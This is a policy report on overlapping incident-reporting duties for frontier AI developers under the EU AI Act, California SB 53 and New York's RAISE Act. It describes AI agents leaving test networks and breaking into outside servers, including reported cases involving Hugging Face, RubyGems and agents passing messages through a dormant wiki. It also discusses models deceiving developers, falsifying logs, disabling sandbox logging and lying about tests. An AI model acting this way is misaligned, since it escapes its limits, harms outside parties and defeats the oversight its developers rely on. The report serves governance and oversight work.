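# Overlapping and Conflicting Incident Reporting Duties for Frontier AI Developers

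## What is an AI incident, and what does a duty to report one consist of?

An AI incident report is a notice, usually to a public authority, that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm, or has acted outside the limits its operator set. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may have to file such reports under the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California and New York, and older rules on cybersecurity, privacy, securities and particular industries. Some developers have also promised reports that no statute requires. Legislators and agencies wrote these rules at different times and for different reasons, so one event can fall under several of them or under none.

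In a hypothetical case, on 2 March a developer gives an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out long tasks by itself) a hacking exercise inside a test network. The network is meant to be sealed, but its gateway is misconfigured. The agent gets onto the internet, logs in to a payroll company's server with a default password, lists some file names, finds nothing relevant to the exercise and returns to the test network. It copies no data. The payroll service keeps running, and nobody is harmed or loses money.

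Whom the developer must tell depends on what each law covers. The payroll company would presumably want to know. A state AI regulator might care that a model left its test environment, but the state's law may cover only events that injure someone. A cybersecurity agency handles break-ins, but its rules may put the duty to report on the company whose server the agent entered, and that company hasn't noticed the break-in. A privacy authority has an interest only if the file names reveal something about a person. In a real case in 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, and California officials said the event fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, while OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI.

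### Kinds of incident

People who write about AI incidents disagree on whether an incident needs a victim. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use the word for any event that caused real-world harm or could have. If the harm happened, they call it a harm event; if it could have happened and didn't, a near miss. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, draws the boundary elsewhere. Under the definitions in *Name it to tame it*, an "AI incident" leads to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. An event that could plausibly lead there is an "AI hazard". So the login at the payroll company is an incident for Wei and Heim and probably only a hazard for the OECD. (Wei and Heim use "hazard" too, but for a flaw in a system before anything has happened.)

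US federal law and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) share a separate definition for computer security. A cybersecurity incident is an event that, without lawful authority, endangers or is about to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. A violation of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy also counts, as does an imminent threat of one. The payroll login clearly meets this definition, since the agent had no right to enter the server or read the file names.

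*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a voluntary guide that NIST issued in October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a newer category, the "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for advanced AI, and this report shortens the full term to "control incident". A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator defined the task or maintained human oversight. Those limits can be implicit, so the developer need not have written down that agents must not access outsiders' servers. The event can happen in development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it counts whether or not it affects an outsider.

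The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Whether an event is a near miss therefore depends on the type of incident being considered. The payroll login is a near miss with respect to harm, but it is a full control incident. If the gateway had blocked the agent, it would have been a control near miss.

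In the agencies' account, a control incident starts with an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident happens to information or a computer system, so one event can be both. Here the developer has had a control incident and the payroll company has had a cybersecurity incident. Each holds only part of the evidence, since the developer has a transcript of the agent's actions and the payroll company has an unexplained login in its records.

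Other control incidents involve no cybersecurity incident. The agencies' examples are agents that move physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contact outside parties without permission, carry out unauthorised financial transactions, or exploit a weakness introduced by human error. The last example is an odd fit for a list of non-cyber events, since a misconfigured server is also a common way into a network. The cybersecurity definition also includes violations of security policy, so an agent that breaks its operator's security rules could satisfy both definitions without endangering anyone's data.

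The new category excludes an agent acting under an attacker's direction, because "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in a web page that the agent reads (a prompt injection), or has built a secret trigger into the model, the agencies treat the resulting behavior as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. This fits the distinction between source and target, because the attacker is the source and the AI system is one of the targets. The lesson for engineers also differs, because in an attack somebody is trying to make the system misbehave, whereas in a control incident nobody told it to, as Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

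Because of the exclusion, a developer may have to find out why its agent acted before it can classify the incident, and searching everything the agent read may take longer than a short deadline allows. It is also unsettled how to classify mixed cases, where an agent goes well beyond what the attacker asked for.

This vocabulary is recent. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed a different pair of categories: attacks on the security of an AI system, and harm caused by an AI system's misuse or malfunction. The payroll login would have fit neither, because nobody attacked the AI system and no harm followed. Unlike the second category, the control incident that the agencies had defined by October does not require harm and excludes deliberate misuse. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed an update of the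 institute's incident response guidelines as future work.

### The parts of a duty

Developers pass on safety information in many ways, few of which are incident reporting in the strict sense. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Incident response means containing an event and recovering from it. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, and the law usually requires it. A duty to report has seven parts.

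| Part | What it settles | In the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Who must report | The developer, the payroll company, or both |
| Trigger | Which facts make an event reportable | Whether a login without harm is enough |
| Clock | How much time the reporter has, and from what moment | Several possible starting dates |
| Recipient | Who gets the report | An AI regulator, a cybersecurity agency, the payroll company |
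| Content | What the report must contain | The bare facts of the login, or also its cause |
| Confidentiality or protection | Who else may see the report, and who may use it against the reporter | Whether the payroll company could obtain it for a lawsuit |
| Penalty | What a missing, late or false report costs | A fine, or nothing if the report was voluntary |

Two rules can agree on six of these and still require separate reports because they differ on the seventh. Triggers vary widely even within one field. When the US Department of Homeland Security compared cyber rules in 2023, it found thresholds ranging from "serious impact" through "substantial loss" to "disruption", and some rules that required a report when an adverse effect was only possible, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023).

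The wording of a reporting trigger affects what companies report. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws. Kesari (2023), as summarised by Wei and Heim, found that companies then did not report thefts of encrypted data even when the thief had also taken the decryption key. In states that ended the exemption for these thefts, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

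GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum disagree about whether mandatory reporting should cover near misses. GovAI wants to include them. The Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, would leave them mostly to voluntary channels, arguing that broad triggers make serious reports harder to find. Its members would bear the burden of a broad trigger, but the worry about volume is real. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Nobody knows yet whether AI incidents follow a similar pattern, but if they do, the number of reports will depend mostly on whether near misses are included. The same figures also support GovAI's position, since a duty limited to harm events would miss most of the incidents that people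 could learn from.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a template for incident reports that covers the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. It also recommends an independent investigative agency, because some of the facts may not be discernible when the report is due. How much a developer can know by then depends heavily on when the reporting period began.

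### When the clock starts

Deadlines for cyber reports in the United States range from one hour to 60 days, and some rules require reports only "promptly" or "without delay", according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*. The length of a deadline is only part of what matters. Suppose every rule in the payroll case allowed exactly 72 hours.

| The clock starts at | What happened that day | Date | Report due |
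|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The agent logs in to the payroll server | 2 March | 5 March |
| Discovery, if it includes what a careful developer would have noticed | A monitor raises an alert that nobody reads | 10 March | 13 March |
| Awareness | An engineer finds the login in a transcript | 24 March | 27 March |
| Determination | The developer's lawyers conclude that the event meets the legal definition | 9 April | 12 April |

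The same allowance gives deadlines 38 days apart, depending on which event starts the clock. If the clock starts when the incident occurs, the deadline can pass before anyone knows about the incident. Starting at awareness is fairer to the developer, but it gives a company that monitors its agents poorly a later deadline than one that monitors them well. Counting the unread alert as discovery removes some of that advantage but leads to arguments about what a careful company would have noticed. Starting at determination is the easiest for the developer to delay, because the developer decides when to make it.

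"Awareness" also doesn't specify what the developer must be aware of. The engineer might see only a strange network address on 24 March and need another week to establish that it belongs to a real company. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* describes a real case from 2026 in which the operator attributed the activity to its own testing roughly a week after an agent's reported escape. Hoefer describes another case, in which the event occurred in July, the developer detected it in late September, and the affected police department was notified in early October.

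A common solution is to report in stages. Wei and Heim suggest that developers send a short notice soon after discovering a severe incident and amend it as they investigate. This largely addresses the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that some deadlines are set as if developers had already finished analyzing the causes, which leads to premature and unreliable reports.

### What reports are for

Reports serve three purposes. They warn people in time to act, so the payroll company can change its password and other developers can check their gateways. They support accountability by letting an authority establish who was at fault and impose a correction or a penalty. They also let people learn from many events by finding causes and patterns, so that fewer recur. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* gives learning as the main reason for incident reporting in fields from healthcare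 to aviation.

Each purpose favours a different design. A warning must be fast and can be useful even with half the facts missing. Learning depends more on detail than on speed, and benefits from reports of near misses. Accountability requires a named reporter and evidence that can withstand challenge, so the reporter's lawyers have a reason to review every sentence before the report is submitted. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher.

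Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries and note that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare. The best example of a system built for learning is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA rather than the aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the regulator, with some exceptions, cannot use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. It would be a poor tool for holding an airline to account, because an enforcer would want the details that NASA removes. The design also does not work everywhere. When the US railway regulator set up a similar programme, also under NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part.

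Evidence also supports using incident reporting for accountability. Kesari found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices. A voluntary, protected channel would be unlikely to have that effect because it carries no threat of consequences.

Whether overlapping duties damage reporting depends on what one measures, and three qualities matter most. The first is timeliness, the time from the event until somebody able to act receives the report. It has to be measured from the event because a report can meet a rule's deadline and still arrive late. In the payroll case, a report on 12 April meets the determination deadline but arrives 41 days after the login, because the developer took 22 days to notice and another 19 to report.

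Completeness covers both the share of reportable events that are reported and the share of relevant facts that each report contains. Estimating the share of events reported requires an independent count of events to compare with the reports. Aviation has such a count for collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and airlines, airports and others report an estimated 91% of them. For AI agents, the count would have to include events that developers missed or did not disclose.

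Candour means stating plainly what the reporter knows, including facts that reflect badly on the reporter. A developer that writes "we do not yet know how the agent got out" has filed a candid report, though an incomplete one. Filling in every field does not make a report candid if it describes the login as a brief connectivity anomaly. Candour is the hardest of the three to judge from outside, and often a lack of it shows only when the reporter's later conduct contradicts the report. Wei and Heim give an example from the car industry, where manufacturers told the US road safety regulator that the defects it was investigating were unrelated to safety, and one of them later recalled its vehicles for those same defects.

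## What must a frontier developer report under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55(1)(c) covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable of these models. They must report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, who must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product.

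Frontier developers' reporting duties come mainly from Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. As adopted, the Act presumes systemic risk in any such model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a level that leading models passed some time ago. Article 73 applies to frontier developers only if they also supply a high-risk system. Suppose another company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, and the tool screens out applicants by ethnicity. That company would report to its national authority under Article 73, while the model's developer might have to report the same event to the AI Office under Article 55.

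### What makes an incident serious

Both duties use the term "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it causes any of the harms in the left-hand column below, whether directly or indirectly. The right-hand column summarises the interpretation in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*.

| Harm in Article 3(49) | How the Commission proposes to interpret it |
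|---|---|
| (a) Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Includes life-threatening injury, a stay in hospital, temporary or permanent impairment, and serious psychological disease |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Irreversible if, for example, the operator must rebuild physical infrastructure or cannot restore essential records |
| (c) Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale |
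| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Property: damage that leaves it unfit for its purpose. Environment: depends on extent, duration and reversibility |

The Commission reads (c) more narrowly than its words suggest. The Act uses the word "serious" for the other harms but not for infringements of rights, so a single unlawful disclosure of one person's data might count on a literal reading. The Commission prefers the narrower reading so that authorities don't receive many reports that call for no action.

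A control incident easily meets the first half of the definition. The Commission treats any function that does not perform as intended as a malfunction, and gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example. It also treats a malfunction as the cause of a harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even when a person's action leads to the harm, such as a doctor relying on a system's wrong reading of a scan. In the payroll case, the agent has plainly malfunctioned by leaving its test network and logging in to an outsider's server. But nobody is hurt, no infrastructure fails, no property is damaged, and a few file names would hardly amount to a large-scale interference with rights. If only the four harms count, the developer probably doesn't have to report the incident.

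The definition is also hard to apply to Article 55, because it covers AI systems and Article 55 covers models. A system is a model (the trained network) together with the software, tools and instructions that let it act. The Commission acknowledges in the draft guidance that Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" only for systems, and it refers model providers to the Code of Practice and to separate guidelines.

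One solution is to ask whether the model's behaviour contributed to the harm the system caused. This works well when the developer runs the agent itself, since it has the model, the tools and the records. It works less well when a customer runs the agent, because the developer may never hear of the harm, and the customer's own tools or instructions may have contributed as much as the model did.

### Reporting to the AI Office

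Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, adds fixed periods in Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter. The middle column below gives those periods as summarized in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. The right-hand column gives the Article 73 limits for comparison.

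| What the incident led to | Code of Practice, for Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate limit |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
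| A serious incident that also harms people's collective interests across several member states (a "widespread infringement") | No separate limit | 2 days |

The Code's periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so they have the usual weakness of an awareness clock.

The Code's five-day category for serious breaches has no counterpart in Article 3(49), the Act's definition of a serious incident. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and nobody is hurt, the theft fits the Code's category, but it fits the Act's definition only if the copying counts as serious harm to property. The Code's signatories appear to have agreed to treat serious breaches as serious incidents in their own right. But a voluntary code cannot expand a statutory definition, so a company that hasn't signed it could dispute that it has to report such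 a breach.

In the payroll case, if the developer has signed the Code and the login is a "serious cybersecurity breach", the report is due on 29 March, five days after the engineer found the login. It is debatable whether one login with a default password is serious enough when the agent copied nothing.

The initial report can be fairly short. It must cover, as far as the developer knows:

- when the incident began and ended
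- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's involvement
- what the developer has done or plans to do
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

If any information is missing, the developer records that. It then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. A developer may group several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest one. It must keep its records for at least five years.

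A developer can leave the root cause for the final report, so the hard part of meeting the five-day limit is recognising in time that the incident is reportable.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the Code's list. act legal would have expected a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. The Commission also states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to data-breach notices under the EU's privacy law, which do not automatically lead to a penalty, but says it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

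That assurance means that a developer concedes nothing by filing a report. It is narrower than a safe harbour, which would be a promise not to use the report against the developer in stated ways. It does not by itself prevent the AI Office from relying on the facts in the report when it decides whether the developer broke the law. The European Commission's draft form for Article 73, *Reporting Template* (2025), has a different disclaimer, which says that a provider submitting the form does not represent that its contents are complete or accurate. That should make it easier to file early.

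*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the reporting commitment, and Meta declined to sign.

A company that has not signed the Code must still report under Article 55. It has no fixed timetable, but Article 55(2) requires it to show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. The company therefore has more room to argue but less certainty. It could defend a report on day 20 as prompt in the circumstances, but if the AI Office thought a report on day four was too late, the company could not cite the Code in its defence.

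### Reporting high-risk systems to national authorities

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case no later than 15, 10 or 2 days after becoming aware of the incident. A provider that finds the cause on day three cannot wait until day 15 to report it. If the provider is still investigating as the limit approaches, it can send an incomplete report and supply the rest later. In the Commission's example, a provider that does not yet know whether an infrastructure failure is irreversible should still report within two days.

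The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But before it informs the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft guidance, relevant alterations include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, edits to log files and the overwriting of training data. Engineers will naturally want to patch a dangerous fault at once, but the patch may change a component that an investigator would want to examine, so the provider may have to notify the authority first.

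Article 55 has no equivalent ban. A developer that retrains a misbehaving model could lose the best evidence of what went wrong, although the Code's record-keeping rules reduce that risk for signatories.

Deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, also have duties. They must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's duties. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission immediately. Where other EU laws already require equivalent reports, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights.

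Article 73's reporting duty does not bind anyone in practice yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules for those systems. It did so through a "digital omnibus", a law that changes several provisions of the AI Act at once. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the omnibus was separated from a wider package and fast-tracked to take effect before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to start. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The omnibus did not postpone Article 55.

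The guidance on Article 73 predates this change. The Commission released a draft for comment in September 2025, with a deadline of 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) described finalisation as the next step. It is unclear whether the Commission has finalised the guidance, so the interpretations above are best treated as proposals. The draft is visibly unfinished. Several lists end in bracketed ellipses, and the entry on the Commission's own role is a single line about an alert system. The Commission also postponed the question of how Article 73 fits with the reporting rules in other EU laws.

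### What the AI Office can do about a missing report

The duty in Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only a year later. It can now demand information and access to a model, carry out its own evaluation, and require the provider to reduce a risk. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines also apply to a provider that supplies incomplete information or refuses corrective measures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that breaches of Article 73 will carry the same maximum.

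Accounts differ on whether the AI Office can take a model off the European market. Soares reports that it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models and can only impose fines. The difference is small, because the AI Office backs its request with the threat of a fine. Scannell adds that a restriction might achieve little if the model remained available on the internet.

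The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It first used its new powers in August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and MLex counted more than 30 companies among the recipients of its requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports, the Commission was asking the two companies how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. If the reporting duty covered such events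 and worked well, the Commission would presumably have known the number already.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January. It mentions a failure to assess risks during internal research as a possible violation. An investigation on that ground could end without deciding whether either company should have filed a report, or filed it sooner.

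### Models that are still in testing

Developers usually run their most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a test meant to stay in a laboratory accidentally reaches the real world, as happened when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in July 2026.

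Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the breach to both the AI Office and the public. Küsters, however, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models on the market.

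OpenAI's notification does not show that a report was legally due, since a company may notify a regulator out of caution. A report is due only if the testing exemption does not apply, the developer is the provider of a model that counts as being on the market, and the event led to a harm that makes it serious. Much of the public argument concerns the exemption, but that condition is probably the easiest of the three for the Commission to establish.

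Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world. His argument is partly persuasive, because an agent inside another company's servers is no longer in a test in any ordinary sense. The exception for real-world testing supports him less than it seems to, because it is meant for planned trials and an escape is not planned. More importantly, losing an exemption does not create a duty, because the Act is built like a product safety law and its duties depend on somebody having put a product on the market.

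The Commission has offered several ways around this. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the main stage of a model's training until the developer retires it. That makes sense for a model that the developer later sells, because the risks of the finished product depend on how the developer trained and tested it. It is less clear how this covers a research model that never goes on sale.

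The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that regulators would judge each incident separately. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, gives some support to the idea that internal use can count. It exempts a developer's own model from the duties if the developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and the use does not affect people's rights. An agent that gets into an outsider's systems could fail the last condition. But a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that case-by-case judgment is "not enough for legal certainty".

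In Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), an unnamed Commission official says that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Euronews article at length.

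The official's test is reasonable as policy, but it fits poorly with the Act's text. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. The test would also make the duty to report depend on whether the victim has customers in Europe, which a developer may not know until well into its investigation.

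A stronger argument starts from a model that was already on sale. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product available in Europe. If it was on the market when the breach happened, OpenAI was certainly its provider, and a harm to which it contributed indirectly could still be reportable. But MLex describes the models as unreleased, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. Whether the breach was reportable would therefore depend on how much the released model contributed.

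The breach best fits the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which OpenAI accepted when it signed the Code. The breach killed nobody and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure.

Bastians and Herbosch's warning about future incidents is easier to defend than their claim about Hugging Face. The argument that the Hugging Face breach had to be reported is reasonable, but it depends on the test having included a released model and on OpenAI having signed the Code. If a developer that had not signed the Code caused the same breach using only an unreleased model, the AI Office would have trouble showing that the developer had to report it.

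Küsters suggests closing this gap by amending the Code or issuing guidance on Article 55 that covers incidents in pre-market evaluation. He points to aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. The EU has nothing comparable for AI. GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation even when a report is clearly due. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission's scientific advisers have raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported.

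### Events that do no measurable harm

The Act does not require developers to report near misses or any other incident that leads to none of the harms in Article 3(49). Only the Code calls for information on near misses, and only as part of a report on a serious incident. In that report, a signatory must describe patterns from its monitoring that could reasonably be connected to the incident, and these can include data on near misses. If the gateway in the payroll case had blocked the agent, the developer would not have had to report the attempt to the AI Office at the time. The attempt might still appear months later in the final report on another agent that escaped and did damage.

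The most awkward cases are control incidents that affect outsiders without doing measurable damage, and the EU has already encountered some. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about a dormant German wiki that its agents had used to pass messages to one another. The agents stole nothing, and no one has shown that they did measurable harm. The Next Web points out that such an event has no obvious reporting deadline. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

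A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI filed no formal report about an earlier event, in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares says the Act required a report, but Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty applies.

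## What do California and New York require?

The California and New York laws cover a model from the time its developer starts training it, even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. Whether the model is on the market, the question that causes so much trouble under the EU AI Act, therefore does not matter. But both laws require reports of very few events, most of which involve death or injury.

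California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the amendment brought New York into line with California on most points. The amendment repealed the first version outright, so 2025 accounts of the RAISE Act may describe rules that never took effect.

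### Which developers must report

The two laws share nearly all their definitions. California's are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in an online archive, and New York's are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so on a literal reading, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's very large open model could also become a frontier developer.

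A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but both acts penalise only large ones for failing to do so. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue would have to report incidents, though neither act would fine it for not reporting them.

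### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition has four limbs, which are the same in both states.

| Event | Must somebody die or be hurt? |
|---|---|
| **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results | Yes |
| **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because enough property damage also counts |
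| **Loss of control:** the developer or user loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or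 theft if a person did it.

The amount of harm that the catastrophe limb requires is not entirely clear. Suppose an agent breaks into a bank by itself and does $10 million of damage. The more natural reading is that this is not reportable under the limb, because the size of the harm is part of the definition of the risk, so the risk materialises only when the damage passes $1 billion or more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured. California officials seem to read it that way, since they said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold. One could also argue that the risk of an autonomous cyberattack has materialised, and that the resulting harm is reportable whatever its size.

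If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, the developer doesn't have to report the theft to California or New York until it has led to an injury. By then the thief may have been running the model in private for a year, and the developer would have little chance of connecting the injury to the theft. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the theft itself can require a report within five days. SB 53's separate chapter on whistleblowers also uses the term "critical safety incident", but there it includes thefts of weights that lead to property damage, so California's legislature did consider broader wording.

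The deception limb is the only one that does not require harm, so it matters most for control incidents. It excludes behaviour seen in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. If researchers test whether a model will lie to its overseers, and it lies, they have nothing to report. The exclusion does not cover all evaluations. A hacking exercise is designed to elicit hacking, so if the agent falsifies its activity log to hide its actions from the developer's monitor, the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

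Developers could argue about this, because a test can have more than one purpose. A test of hacking skill might also include a monitor that the agent could fool, and the developer could then call any deception an intended result. The developer's written plan for the test, if it has one, would be the best evidence of what the test was meant to elicit.

Even outside an evaluation, the deception must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and neither act explains how to measure the increase. An agent that lies about having run a unit test has deceived its developer, but few people would say that this makes mass casualties more likely. An agent that disables the logging on its own sandbox is a harder case. The developer makes the first judgment, and if it decides that the risk has not materially increased, the state may never learn about the incident.

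The payroll agent from the earlier example meets none of the four limbs, since it hurt nobody and hid nothing.

### Reporting to California

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The law does not define discovery, so a developer could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until it knows every fact that makes the event reportable, including the injury and the model's part in causing it.

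If the developer finds that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an authority suited to the incident, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours. The act doesn't say clearly whether this notice replaces the report to Cal OES, so a careful developer would send both.

The 24-hour rule has a gap, because it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose an escaped agent has taken over a hospital's ventilators, and the developer finds out before any patient is harmed. If the agent has not deceived its developer, the wording of the act does not require the developer to warn anyone under this rule, even though the danger is imminent. Most developers would surely warn the hospital anyway.

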